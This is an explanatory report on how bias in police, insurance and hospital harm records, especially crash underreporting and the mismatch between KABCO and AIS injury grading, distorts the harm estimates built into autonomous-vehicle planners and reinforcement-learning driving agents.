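# How biases in administrative harm records distort AI objectives learned from them

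## What harm records contain and how AI systems come to use them

A harm record documents an injury, loss or offence for an administrative purpose. Police officers fill in crash reports and log crimes, insurers open claims, hospitals keep patient files, and some regulators require companies to report accidents involving their products. Governments and researchers have long used such records to count casualties and decide which roads to rebuild. Engineers now also fit statistical models to these records and use the models' predictions in AI systems, so that a self-driving car, for instance, can compare two manoeuvres by how badly each might hurt somebody.

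Most people who write harm records measure harm only as a by-product of another job. A model fitted to the records reproduces their omissions and errors, and a system that minimises the model's estimate of harm then acts on those errors. Different kinds of records contain different errors, mainly because their writers and the reasons for writing them differ.

### Who writes the records, and why

A police crash report is a standard form that an officer completes at the scene or soon after. It records the time and place, the vehicles, the type of crash, some details of what the drivers were doing, and a one-letter injury grade for each person. Burdett, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Accuracy of “Serious Injury” Reporting* that the officers are not usually medical professionals and have many other tasks at the scene. Their grades are still used in the cost-benefit analyses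 that guide road-safety spending, and US states must report both serious-injury and fatal crashes to the federal government. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, draws a national sample from these reports, called the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS). Anyone can download it, which partly explains why developers of driving software use it.

A crime record begins when a victim or witness calls the police, or when officers come across an incident themselves. An officer or records clerk gives the event an offence code, a time and a place, and adds what the police know about the victim and any suspect. The entry opens an investigation and is later included in official crime counts. It records seriousness by legal category, so a broken jaw and a bruised jaw may get the same assault code. Arrest records, by contrast, document what the police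 did, and they include some people who committed no offence.

An insurance claim starts when a policyholder, or someone the policyholder hurt, asks for money. The file holds a description of the loss, bills and repair estimates, and a running record of what the insurer has paid and expects to pay. Much of it is produced by an adjuster, who assesses the loss for the insurer and settles what the company owes. That amount depends on the injury, but also on policy limits and who was at fault. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) used data from motor insurers and police to estimate what US crashes cost. They treated payments on fraudulent claims and the share of injury costs that insurers compensate as needing separate accounting.

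Company incident reports come from the firm that made or operated the product, usually because a regulator requires them. In driving, the main example is NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system (software that does all of the driving) or a Level 2 assistance system (software that steers and brakes while a human supervises) was running at the time of the crash or in the 30 seconds before. A third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, according to NHTSA's data page. Companies now have five days to report a crash that killed somebody, sent them to hospital, struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag, according to NHTSA's 2026 supporting statement for the rule. They include other reportable crashes of automated driving systems in monthly reports. NHTSA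 wants enough information to identify the crashes that warrant follow-up, according to a May 2026 Federal Register notice. The order does not apply to companies that have not received it or to individual car owners. Outside driving, the nearest equivalent for AI systems is the public incident database, which editors compile largely from news reports.

Hospital records come closest to measuring injury. Clinicians write them to treat patients and bill for the treatment, and can draw on scans and surgery, whereas a police officer only sees the person at the roadside. Trained coders may then convert the notes into severity scores. In New South Wales, according to the NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *Injury scoring*, accredited staff at each hospital's trauma registry do this, and the state registry includes only patients with moderate to critical injuries. Hospital data therefore have their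 own threshold for inclusion. They also seldom include impact speed or crash angle, so researchers match them to police reports on the same people, a procedure known as record linkage.

### Two scales for the same injury

US police grade injuries on KABCO, a scale that the National Safety Council developed in 1966. The grades are K (killed), A (suspected serious injury), B (suspected minor injury), C (possible injury) and O (no apparent injury). Under federal guidance, A injuries include a broken or distorted arm or leg, a deep cut that exposes muscle or organs, unconsciousness on leaving the scene, paralysis, and a suspected injury to the skull, chest or abdomen that goes beyond bruises and small cuts. An officer can check most of these by eye, but the last depends more on the officer's judgment.

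Hospital coders use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). The scale belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM). AAAM's *About AIS* describes it as anatomically based and derived by consensus, with experts agreeing on the relative severity of each kind of damage to each body region. MAIS is the highest AIS grade among a person's injuries, or 0 if there are none. A teaching case in UBC Wiki's *Injury Criteria, Scaling, and Databases* concerns an unbelted 23-year-old who drove an SUV into a tree. Her completely shattered spleen is grade 5, and a mild swelling of her brain is grade 3. Based on those two injuries, her MAIS is 5, and it would still be 5 without the brain injury.

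Researchers often use MAIS3+, meaning a MAIS of 3 or more, as a threshold. According to AAAM's *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*, the European Commission and the EU's High Level Group on Road Safety agreed in January 2013 to define a serious road injury as MAIS3+.

Suppose a pedestrian's only injury is a simple fracture of the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg. A broken leg is on the federal list, so an officer who follows the guidance enters an A, suspected serious injury. A coder gives the same fracture an AIS grade of 2, moderate, so the pedestrian's MAIS is 2, one below the European threshold. Both are correct under their own definitions of "serious", but an analyst who treats A and MAIS3+ as equivalent will misclassify this pedestrian.

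This mismatch affects NHTSA because its national databases built on police reports, including CRSS, contain only KABCO letters, while its cost estimates use MAIS. *KABCO-to-MAIS Translators* (Wang, 2023) documents the agency's conversion tables. Each table has a column for each KABCO letter, another for injuries of unknown severity, and a row for each MAIS grade. The entries in a column add up to 1. In the A column, for example, they give the fractions of A injuries that count as MAIS 1, MAIS 2 and so on. Separate tables cover belted occupants, unbelted occupants, and pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as one group. The tables convert totals well enough for national cost estimates, but they cannot be used to tell which of two people with an A has a ruptured spleen.

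### Cost functions and harm estimates

A cost function is the quantity that engineers build or train an AI system to keep low. In a route planner, it might be travel time. A harm estimate is a prediction of how much harm an event or action causes, made by a model fitted to harm records. This report is about what happens when a cost function includes a harm estimate.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that uses harm estimates learned from crash records. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate paths for the car, removes those that break its validity rules, and follows the remaining path with the lowest cost. The cost is a sum of terms for risk, comfort and mobility (getting to the destination quickly). Risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it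 would do, which is scored from 0 to 1 and estimated by a regression on CRSS. The designers had to define harm before they used any data. They left out property damage and deliberately avoided ranking death against a lifelong disability.

Some cost functions for harm need no such regression. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) train the middle car in a line of three to brake, using a penalty computed from the cars' masses and the square of their closing speed. This penalty does not depend on an officer's judgement, but it is roughly a measure of energy, and linking it to a person's injuries relies on earlier studies that related closing speed to how badly drivers were hurt.

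When an AI system does use harm records, three quantities are easy to confuse: the harm that happened, the harm recorded and the harm predicted. Suppose a car knocks down a cyclist, who breaks a collarbone and has a concussion. The police report codes the injury as C, "possible injury". A model trained on thousands of such reports predicts a 4 per cent chance of serious injury for a collision at that speed and angle. Training compares the prediction only with the record. A good fit on reports held back from training therefore shows that the model predicts reports well, but does not establish whether it predicts injuries well.

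Harm estimates have several uses in AI systems. A planner can use them to choose a manoeuvre while the car is moving. The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) could use such an estimate directly, since it defines risk as the expected severity of a collision, averaged over the other road user's possible positions, headings and speeds. Harm estimates can also serve as a penalty during training. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a driving agent to maximise reward while keeping its expected total risk, which combines collision probability and severity of harm, below a fixed threshold. They take their risk formula from the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues. In allocation, the estimate is the target used to rank places or people. Police forces have sent patrols to places with high predicted crime, and health systems have offered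 extra care to patients with high predicted need or cost. A company or regulator can also use recorded harm as a benchmark for release, by asking whether automated cars crash less than human drivers do. Geisslinger and colleagues regard the current safety level with human drivers as a first indication of how much risk is acceptable, though they think the public will want automated cars to be considerably safer.

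### Three errors, and the notation for them

Let S be the true severity of a case and S* its recorded severity, both on the same scale. Let R = 1 if the case enters the database and R = 0 otherwise, so S* exists only when R = 1. Let x be the model's inputs, such as speed and angle. A designer wants to know E(S | x), the average true severity of cases with those inputs. Fitting a model to the database yields something close to E(S* | x, R = 1), the average recorded severity of recorded cases with those inputs. Three kinds of error cause the gap between these two averages.

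Underreporting occurs when harm leaves no entry in a given database, so S > 0 but R = 0. For example, a cyclist swerves to avoid a car door, falls, breaks a wrist and takes a taxi to hospital, and nobody calls the police. This crash is missing from police records but not from hospital records, which is why underreporting is defined relative to a particular database.

Severity misclassification means that the case is recorded (R = 1) but S* differs from what a medical or other reference standard shows. For example, a driver complains of sore ribs after a side impact and the officer codes the injury as C, but that evening a surgeon removes the driver's spleen. An analysis on the website Care for Crash Victims uses the term "occult" for injuries like this one, of AIS grade 3 or more, whose signs may not be evident before hospital or even in the emergency department. S also depends to some extent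 on the edition of AIS in use, because AAAM has revised the scale several times as emergency response and treatment improved.

Recording is selective when the chance that a harm is recorded depends on who was harmed, where, by whom, or which body keeps the record. For example, two slow collisions might each leave a pedestrian with a bruised knee. If a robotaxi caused one of them, its operator has five days to report it to NHTSA, while the one caused by a human driver may never be recorded. In symbols, P(R = 1 | S, g) changes with the group or place g even when S stays the same. An error is differential if its size differs between the groups, places or actions being compared. Misclassification can also be differential, for example if officers overlook internal injuries more often in old people than in young ones.

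The chance that a harm is recorded may also depend on its severity, as when people do not report mild crashes because they are mild. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. Suppose 100 injury crashes happen at a junction, 20 of them serious, and the police record all 20 serious crashes but only 40 of the 80 minor ones. The police file then undercounts the crashes, at 60, and overstates their typical severity, because a third of the recorded crashes are serious but only a fifth of all the crashes were. If the police had missed 40 crashes regardless of severity, the file would hold about 12 serious and 48 minor ones, so the count would still be 60 but the serious share would be correct. The same 40 missing minor crashes can therefore make the junction look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on whether the cost function uses the number of crashes or their severity.

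## From a crash database to a driving objective

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues is a good case for tracing police crash reports through to a driving decision. The designers published their equations, and their institute at the Technical University of Munich keeps the code in TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* repository. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger's 2024 doctoral thesis, explains the harm model at greater length than the 2022 preprint.

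### From crash reports to a harm score

The main input to the harm model is delta-v, the change in a road user's velocity during the crash. If two bodies collide and then move on together, conservation of momentum gives road user A a delta-v of

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed just before the crash, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the closing speed, and the fraction is B's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's delta-v is 1,500/1,575 of 50 km/h, or 47.6 km/h, and the car's is 2.4 km/h. The planner therefore estimates harm separately for each party to a collision.

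Geisslinger and colleagues turned delta-v into a harm score by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted it to CRSS, and they describe the outcome as an injury of MAIS3+:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c0 − c1·Δv − c_area))

The coefficient c0 sets the level of the curve, c1 sets how fast harm rises with delta-v, and c_area shifts the curve according to which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Separate regressions cover protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. At the same delta-v, the estimated harm is higher for unprotected users.

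H is a probability, though the planner uses it as a degree of harm. A crash with a 30 per cent chance of a grade 3 injury and one with a 30 per cent chance of a grade 5 injury both score 0.3, if neither can cause any other serious injury. A crash that could cause nothing worse than grade 2 should score zero. Scoring serious injuries alike is partly deliberate, since the designers did not want to rank the gravest outcomes against each other. They also left out age and sex, so H for a pedestrian is an average over the pedestrians in the data.

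The preprint contains no values for the coefficients, and Geisslinger's harm chapter plots the curves without them, so this example uses invented values of c0 = 4 and c1 = 0.2 per metre per second. It has no c_area because the victim is a pedestrian. If the car above is travelling at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's delta-v is 7.9 m/s and H = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 1.59)), or about 0.08. At 50 km/h, delta-v is 13.2 m/s and H is about 0.21. Because the coefficients are invented, only the shape of the curve applies to the real model.

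Because of that shape, H never reaches zero. With these values it is 0.018 at a delta-v of zero, where there should be no injury. Geisslinger acknowledges the inaccuracy but considers it insignificant, because no collisions should occur at that point. However, the error also affects slow collisions. For a car moving at 5 km/h, the formula gives 0.023, most of which is the 0.018 it gives at zero.

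### From a harm score to a chosen path

To get the probability of a collision, the planner uses a neural network that predicts where each road user will be, with a spread of possible positions around the likeliest one. It then works out how probable it is that the other road user and the car will overlap. For a candidate path u at time t, the risk to one road user is

R(u, t) = p(u, t) × H(u, t)

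The planner looks two seconds ahead and replans every tenth of a second. For each road user, it keeps only the highest value of R over those two seconds. Adding the values would count the same possible collision many times, because a pedestrian who is in the way after 1.0 seconds is probably still there after 1.1. Suppose that, for one pedestrian, a path has p = 0.02 and H = 0.21 at one moment, and p = 0.04 and H = 0.08 later, once the car has slowed. The values of R are 0.0042 and 0.0032, so the planner keeps 0.0042 as the path's risk for that pedestrian.

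Geisslinger and colleagues treat collisions with different road users as independent and combine their risks as 1 − Π(1 − R_i), where R_i is the risk from a collision with road user i. They do this only for the car's own risk, and only when checking it against a limit, because the car cannot detect all the dangers that other road users pose to each other.

That limit is R_max, the maximum acceptable risk. The planner sorts candidate paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above R_max, and valid. It must choose from the best level available. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed R_max and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. If no valid path exists, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares the remaining paths on risk alone.

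The preprint leaves the value of R_max open. In a follow-up, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), Geisslinger and three co-authors tried to quantify accepted risk by comparing automated cars with other forms of transport. They also ran 2,000 simulated scenarios and found that lower limits can reduce risk. Whether a path exceeds any such limit depends on the absolute level of H, so an error that raised every harm estimate by the same factor could still push a path over the limit.

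Among valid paths, the planner takes the one with the lowest total cost. The risk part of that cost is itself a weighted sum:

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

| Term | Formula, for n road users | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| J_B, Bayes | Sum of R_i, divided by n | Keeps average risk low |
| J_E, equality | Average difference between R_i and R_j over all pairs | Keeps risks similar |
| J_M, maximin | (Largest H_i)^γ, with γ ≥ 1 | Keeps the worst possible harm low, however unlikely it is |
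| J_R, responsibility | Sum of r_i·R_i, with r_i from 0 to just under 1 | Gives less weight to people responsible for the risk |

One online copy of the preprint has J_B where the last term should have J_R. That error would cancel the first term and remove average risk from the cost. The version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has J_R.

The designers gave J_R the same weight as J_B so that the planner would never increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. Their printed formulas do not guarantee this, because J_B is divided by the number of road users and J_R is not. With five road users and r_i = 0.5, the two terms together put a weight of w_B × (0.2 − 0.5) on that person's risk. This weight is negative, so extra risk to that person would lower the cost. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would fix this. In the thesis, Geisslinger gives responsibility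 a separate weight.

Harm estimates affect J_M more directly than the other three terms, which multiply H by a usually small collision probability. J_M uses H without that probability, and the exponent γ only brings J_M's typical size closer to that of the other terms. A road user whose harm the model overestimates can therefore dominate J_M even when a collision with that person is very unlikely.

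The preprint's simulations weighted the principles equally. For the thesis, Geisslinger took weights from an unrepresentative online survey of 247 people, who favoured the Bayes principle and cared less about equality. Across the preprint's 2,000 scenarios, the planner shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, compared with a planner that minimised only the car's own risk. The risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the risk to the car rose. These simulations left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

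The crashes were simulated, so the harm totals in this comparison also come from a model. The experiment is good evidence that the planner lowers the risk it calculates, but it could not have exposed a mistake in H. TUM (2023) reported in February that validation had so far taken place in simulation and that the researchers planned road tests with the research vehicle EDGAR.

### The same equation in reinforcement learning

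Li and Okhrin use the harm equation differently, to train a driving agent by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the agent receives a reward for driving well and a cost for creating risk, and it gradually adjusts its policy π, the rule by which it picks actions. The cost is w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M, the planner's risk cost without the responsibility term.

Let J(π) be the total reward that the policy can expect, and let C_t be the risk cost at step t. The expected total cost is

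D(π) = E[Σ γ^t·C_t]

where γ is now a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. Training maximises J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η, where η is the limit on risk. To solve this, they use the Lagrangian form

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ·(D(π) − η)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes risk. While D(π) is above the limit η, training raises λ, which increases the penalty for risky driving. Once D(π) falls below η, λ can drop towards zero, and the agent gains little from driving even more safely. An underestimate of harm can therefore make a policy appear to meet the limit when it does not.

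The reward also accounts for harm, using values that Li and Okhrin set by hand without crash records. The agent gets 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

They trained the agent on 1,300 real traffic scenarios from the robotaxi company Waymo's dataset and tested it on 75 others. Risk costs were close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes, so the agent had few chances to learn from them. To address this, the researchers more often replayed the moments when the agent's predictions of reward and cost were furthest off. With the strictest limit, η = 0.6, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, against 0.398 for an agent trained without any risk cost. The spread was wide, at ±0.074 and ±0.177 respectively. The average was 0.099 for an agent whose cost covered only its own car's risk.

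Those figures again use H. The study also looked at time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if they kept their speed and course. This measure needs no injury data. Li and Okhrin counted the moments when it fell below two seconds while risk to others exceeded 0.25. The agent that considered everybody's risk had only three isolated cases, and the agent without a risk cost had the most. This is somewhat better evidence that the driving itself became more cautious, although the risk estimate used in the count still depends on the harm equation.

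The Waymo recordings show how people move in traffic, not how badly crashes hurt them. Apart from the fixed collision penalties, the agent learns about severity from an equation that other researchers fitted to CRSS, and Li and Okhrin describe no new fit to injury data. Using the equation in training also makes a mistake in it harder to correct. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, an engineer can replace the coefficients and the next path will reflect the change. Once trained, Li and Okhrin's agent chooses actions without calculating H, because the effect of H is already in its neural network's weights, so correcting the harm estimate means training the agent again.

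### What the fit inherits

CRSS covers only police-reported crashes, but the planner's collision probability covers any contact between the car and another road user, including bumps nobody would report. So the planner multiplies the chance of any collision by the chance of serious injury in a *reported* collision. If the crashes missing from police reports are mostly minor, the product overestimates the chance of serious injury.

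Suppose the police record a share q1 of serious crashes and a share q0 of all others, regardless of speed. The odds of serious injury in the file are then q1/q0 times the true odds. In the logistic form, this lowers c0 by ln(q1/q0) and leaves c1 unchanged. At the junction in the previous section, the police recorded every serious crash and half of the minor ones, so the odds double. If the invented coefficients are the true ones, H for the pedestrian rises from 0.08 to 0.15 at 30 km/h and from 0.21 to 0.34 at 50 km/h.

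Real reporting rates are unlikely to be so uniform. If the police miss slow minor crashes more often than fast minor ones, the inflation is greatest at low speeds, and the fitted curve is too flat as well as too high. Reporting rates may also differ between car occupants and cyclists, who are modelled with separate regressions. The planner would then compare a driver's H with a cyclist's H even though the two contain different errors.

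Geisslinger describes severity in CRSS as graded on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, but CRSS, as Wang documents, contains only KABCO letters. Neither the preprint nor the thesis chapter on harm describes a conversion between the two scales. For details of the regression, Geisslinger refers readers to a 2021 thesis by Tobias Geissenberger, which TUMFTM lists as a bachelor's thesis.

The meaning of H depends on that missing step. If the fit counted grades K and A as MAIS3+, H is the probability that an officer records a death or suspects a serious injury. The pedestrian with the broken fibula would then count as a serious case, although the fracture is only grade 2. If the fit used NHTSA's conversion tables instead, everyone graded A within the same class of road user would get the same chance of MAIS3+, whether the crash was slow or fast. This would erase real differences between slow and fast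 crashes within a grade, which would tend to flatten the curve. Either choice might be acceptable for some purposes, but they give different numbers, and a reader cannot tell from the equation which was used.

The inputs have errors too. According to Geisslinger, the student thesis explains how to *estimate* a vehicle's mass and the angle and area of impact. Speed is even harder to estimate, because an officer who arrives after a crash has not measured it. Random errors in recorded speed generally make a fitted slope too shallow, even if every injury grade is right.

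Geisslinger and colleagues did find one bias in their data and adjusted for it. When they included the area of impact, the regression implied that a crash into the driver's side was worse than the same crash into the other side. Geisslinger explains that the driver's seat is more likely to be occupied. The team therefore made the harm values the same for left and right, because they knew from outside the data that the two sides should be alike. They have no comparable rule for how many cyclists' crashes the police should have recorded. Even the adjusted values may be too low for an occupied seat if they average over crashes in which the passenger seat was empty.

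More generally, the designers warn in the preprint that bias in the modelling automatically influences the planner's ethical decisions. They do not discuss unreported crashes or officers' grading. The limitations they stress concern collision probability, which allows for uncertainty about how other people will move but not for errors in detecting those people. In the thesis, Geisslinger also discusses traffic situations that are rare in the data used for the movement predictions. For future work, Li and Okhrin similarly want better predictions of how pedestrians and cyclists move. Fixing these weaknesses would improve p but leave H unchanged.

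### Planners with other sources of severity

Some planners predict several grades of injury instead of a single threshold. *Autonomous Vehicle Cost Prediction Based Decision Making Framework For Unavoidable Collisions* describes one that uses a decision tree and multinomial logistic regression, which gives a probability for each grade. Such a planner can distinguish a moderate injury from a minor one, but its designers must decide how much weight to give each grade. It also needs accurate labels at every boundary between grades, whereas a model that predicts only MAIS3+ injury needs them at one.

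Physics can replace some of the records, as it does in the braking penalty of Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) combines a physical model with injury data. In its scenario, a car with two occupants must either hit a rigid barrier or steer into two pedestrians. In one run, the car starts braking at 20 m/s, ten metres from both the barrier and the pedestrians, and hits at 17.3 m/s.

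For the barrier, Pickering and Burnham treat the car as a mass on a spring and fit the spring's stiffness to detailed simulation data for a 2010 Toyota Yaris. The front of the car crumples by v·√(m/k), where v is the car's speed, m its mass and k the stiffness, so doubling the speed doubles the crumpling. They regard the risk to the occupants as low up to 0.59 metres, the depth that the crumple zone can absorb without intruding on the cabin. This estimate doesn't rely on a police officer's judgement, but it does assume that the depth of crumpling is a good guide to injury.

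The pedestrian injury estimates come from historical data on impact speed and injury. One source is a British project that worked with two police forces to investigate crashes, including 108 between vehicles and pedestrians, and graded injuries by the government's categories of slight, severe and fatal. The planner converts crumpling and pedestrian impact speed into costs on a common scale and steers towards the lower cost. If the pedestrian data are biased, the barrier model does not offset the error, because the two estimates come from different sources.

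Pickering and Burnham report that about a third of the severe injuries in these data occurred at impact speeds below 30 km/h. This is a share of severe injuries, not a pedestrian's chance of being severely injured at such speeds. To calculate that chance, an analyst would also need to know how many pedestrians had slight injuries or none after slow impacts, and those people are the least likely to appear in a crash file.

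## Crashes that never reach the police file

Because mild crashes often go unreported, a crash file contains too few crashes, and the average crash in it is too severe. Bayes' rule gives the size of the second error. With S for true severity and R = 1 for a recorded case, as before,

P(S = s | R = 1) = P(R = 1 | S = s) × P(S = s) / P(R = 1)

The left side is grade s's share of the recorded cases. It equals the grade's true share multiplied by its recording rate and divided by the overall recording rate. If the police record 90 per cent of one grade but only 60 per cent of all cases, that grade's share of the file is one and a half times its true share. If they record every grade at the same rate, the mix of severities in the file is correct however many cases are missing.

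### The size of the error in US data

Blincoe and colleagues estimate these recording rates for the United States in 2019. According to their figures, 59.7 per cent of the vehicles damaged in crashes that hurt nobody are missing from police reports. For people in injury crashes, including those who were not hurt themselves, the missing share falls as severity rises:

| Grade | People in police reports | All people | Missing from police reports | Share of police file | True share |
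|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS 0 | 2,349,202 | 4,525,901 | 48.1% | 43.4% | 50.1% |
| MAIS 1 | 2,561,954 | 3,875,265 | 33.9% | 47.3% | 42.9% |
| MAIS 2 | 310,848 | 427,119 | 27.2% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| MAIS 3 | 132,222 | 141,167 | 6.3% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| MAIS 4, MAIS 5 and deaths | 62,972 | 62,972 | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Total | 5,417,198 | 9,032,424 | 40.0% | 100% | 100% |

In the police file, 195,194 people died or had MAIS3+ injuries, which is 3.6 per cent of everyone in it. The share among all people in injury crashes is 2.3 per cent, so the file overstates the chance of serious injury by a factor of about 1.6. The ratio of the reporting rates gives the same factor, since the police record 95.6 per cent of serious cases and 60 per cent of all cases.

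Only 8,945 of 204,139 serious injuries are missing, so a cost function that adds up serious injuries would lose about 4 per cent of them. One that uses the chance of serious injury per person would be about 60 per cent too high. One that counts all injuries would miss 1.4 million people, or nearly a third.

The factor of 1.6 also depends on whom the analyst includes. If only injured people are counted, the MAIS3+ share is 6.4 per cent in the police file and 4.5 per cent in reality, a factor of 1.4. Adding damage-only crashes, with one person per damaged vehicle, raises the factor to about 2.1. The last comparison fits Geisslinger and colleagues' planner most closely, because the planner multiplies H by the probability of any contact.

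Similarly, the average recorded crash does more harm than the average crash overall. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *The Economic and Societal Impact Of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2010 (Revised)*, attribute 89 per cent of the total harm from crashes, including lost quality of life, to police-reported crashes. In 2019, only 47 per cent of crashes were in police reports. If those crashes still accounted for 89 per cent of the harm, the average recorded crash would have been about 1.9 times as harmful as the average crash.

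Most of the missing crashes never had a police report, and little of this error comes from how NHTSA samples police reports for CRSS. The states' own totals for police-reported crashes came within 0.4 per cent of the CRSS estimate, although other ways of combining the state data gave differences of up to 8 per cent.

### How NHTSA estimated the missing crashes

The estimated shares of crashes missing from police records come from a telephone survey and several later adjustments. For NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015), interviewers called people across the country between December 2009 and May 2010 and asked about crashes in the previous 12 months. They screened 32,734 people and collected details of 2,299 crashes. After weighting, 35.6 per cent of the damage-only crashes and 15.4 per cent of the injury crashes had not been reported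 to the police.

Respondents mostly said they had not reported a crash because the damage or injury was too minor, so these crashes are missing not at random. Crashes with no other vehicle involved also went unreported more often, probably because there was no second driver to dispute fault. Respondents gave a missing licence, a suspended licence or a lack of insurance as the reason for only 11 of the 697 unreported crashes. NHTSA suspects that some respondents did not want to admit to these reasons.

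The sample contained only 77 unreported injury crashes, and the 95 per cent interval for the unreported share runs from 10.9 to 19.8 per cent. The response rate for crash interviews was 15.2 per cent. If people with minor crashes were less willing to spend 15 minutes discussing them, the true unreported share could be higher.

Scaled up to the whole population, the survey answers implied about 5.4 million injuries in crashes that respondents said the police knew about, but the states' police files had only 2.97 million. Blincoe and colleagues (2015) suggest several reasons. Some people may have placed an older crash within the past year. Others may have noticed a sore neck only after the officer had left, or filed a report themselves that never entered the police count. The interviewers did not check answers against police files. Researchers on a similar survey in 1981 did, and could not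 find a report for about half of the crashes that people said had one.

To get a rate for each MAIS grade, Blincoe and colleagues first set aside 2.4 million people who said they were injured but had not sought treatment, counting them as MAIS 0. That left 316,000 people who had received treatment after unreported crashes and 636,000 who said the police knew about their crash but who did not appear in the police counts. This second group makes up two-thirds of the "unreported" injuries in the 2010 figures. Its size was calculated by subtraction, so it includes any error in the survey total or the police total.

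The analysts then spread both groups across the MAIS grades, using the mix of grades among people who had *not* stayed in hospital. An algorithm had derived the AIS grades from respondents' yes-or-no answers about their injuries. Someone with a grade 4 or 5 injury would almost certainly stay in hospital, so this mix was very unlikely to include such injuries. The zero at MAIS 4 and above is therefore partly a product of the method. A zero is plausible, since a crash that severe usually brings an ambulance and a police car. But the survey data don't establish it, and six of the 77 people hurt in unreported crashes had spent at least one night in hospital.

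For the 2019 figures, Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the old injury rates by 1.51 to account for other people hurt in the same vehicle, since the original rates covered only the respondents' own injuries. They assumed that those people had the same mix of injuries as the respondents. The scaling raised the missing share at MAIS 1 from 25.4 to 33.9 per cent. They ran no new survey, so the 2019 shares still describe how people reported crashes in 2009 and 2010.

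For damage-only crashes, insurance data raised the estimated share missing from police reports from the survey's 35.6 per cent to 59.7 per cent. Insurers had paid 16.9 million claims for vehicles whose owners were unhurt, while the survey implied only 11.2 million. Blincoe and colleagues scaled up the claims to account for crashes that drivers don't report to their insurers, and estimated a total of 21.5 million vehicles, of which police reports covered 8.7 million. They estimated that drivers had told the police about 5.1 million of the missing vehicles, but no officer wrote a report, often because the damage was below a state's reporting threshold.

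The share of crashes missing from police files also depends on what counts as a crash. NHTSA cites an earlier study that put cameras in the cars of 109 drivers around Washington, DC. The cameras recorded 82 crashes, and the police had reports on only 15 of them. But 49 of the 82 were minor events, such as striking a kerb or running over a small animal, which no state would expect drivers to report.

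These weaknesses affect the factor of 1.6 mainly through the mild grades. If the police missed only half as many people at MAIS 0 and MAIS 1, the factor would fall to about 1.3. If they missed one in ten survivors with grade 4 or 5 injuries, it would still be just under 1.6. The police-reported column also has errors, since many people's grades were converted from KABCO letters. The direction of the bias is much more certain than its size.

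### What biased samples did to pedestrian risk curves

Road-safety researchers faced this problem long before anyone built a planner on crash data. They fit injury risk curves, which give the probability of death or of a given grade of injury at each speed. The planner's H is one such curve.

In *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk* (2011), Rosén, Stigson and Sander reviewed every study they could find of how a pedestrian's risk of death depends on a car's impact speed. All the studies found that the risk rises with speed, but their estimates of the risk varied widely. Every paper written before 2000 overestimated it, because each analysed data heavily biased towards severe and fatal injuries without adjusting for the bias. Later papers, which used less biased data or adjusted for the bias, still found a steep rise, but their risk estimates were substantially lower.

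The usual adjustment is to weight the cases. Suppose investigators visit every fatal pedestrian crash in a region but only a quarter of the others. Their file has 10 deaths and 30 survivors at impact speeds near 50 km/h, which suggests a 25 per cent risk of death. Each survivor in the file represents four in the region, so the weighted risk is 10 deaths among 130 people, or 7.7 per cent.

In *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, Rosén and Sander credit the lower and more accurate estimates to such weights and to a large random sample from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), whose teams travel to crash sites and later reconstruct the speeds. But weighting only makes a sample match some reference count. If that count is the police total, pedestrians whose crashes the police never heard about are still missing after the weighting.

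### How the intercept and the slope move

Let the recording rates from the previous section, q1 for serious cases and q0 for all others, now vary with delta-v, v. If H* is the risk of serious injury among recorded people, then for a pedestrian

ln[H* / (1 − H*)] = −c0 + c1·v + ln[q1(v) / q0(v)]

In the 2019 figures for people in injury crashes, q1 is 95.6 per cent and q0 is 59.2 per cent on average, so the last term is 0.48. If that term were the same at every speed, only the intercept would change. With the invented slope of 0.2 per metre per second, the change would equal 2.4 m/s of delta-v, so the fitted curve would give each collision the true harm of one whose delta-v is about 9 km/h higher.

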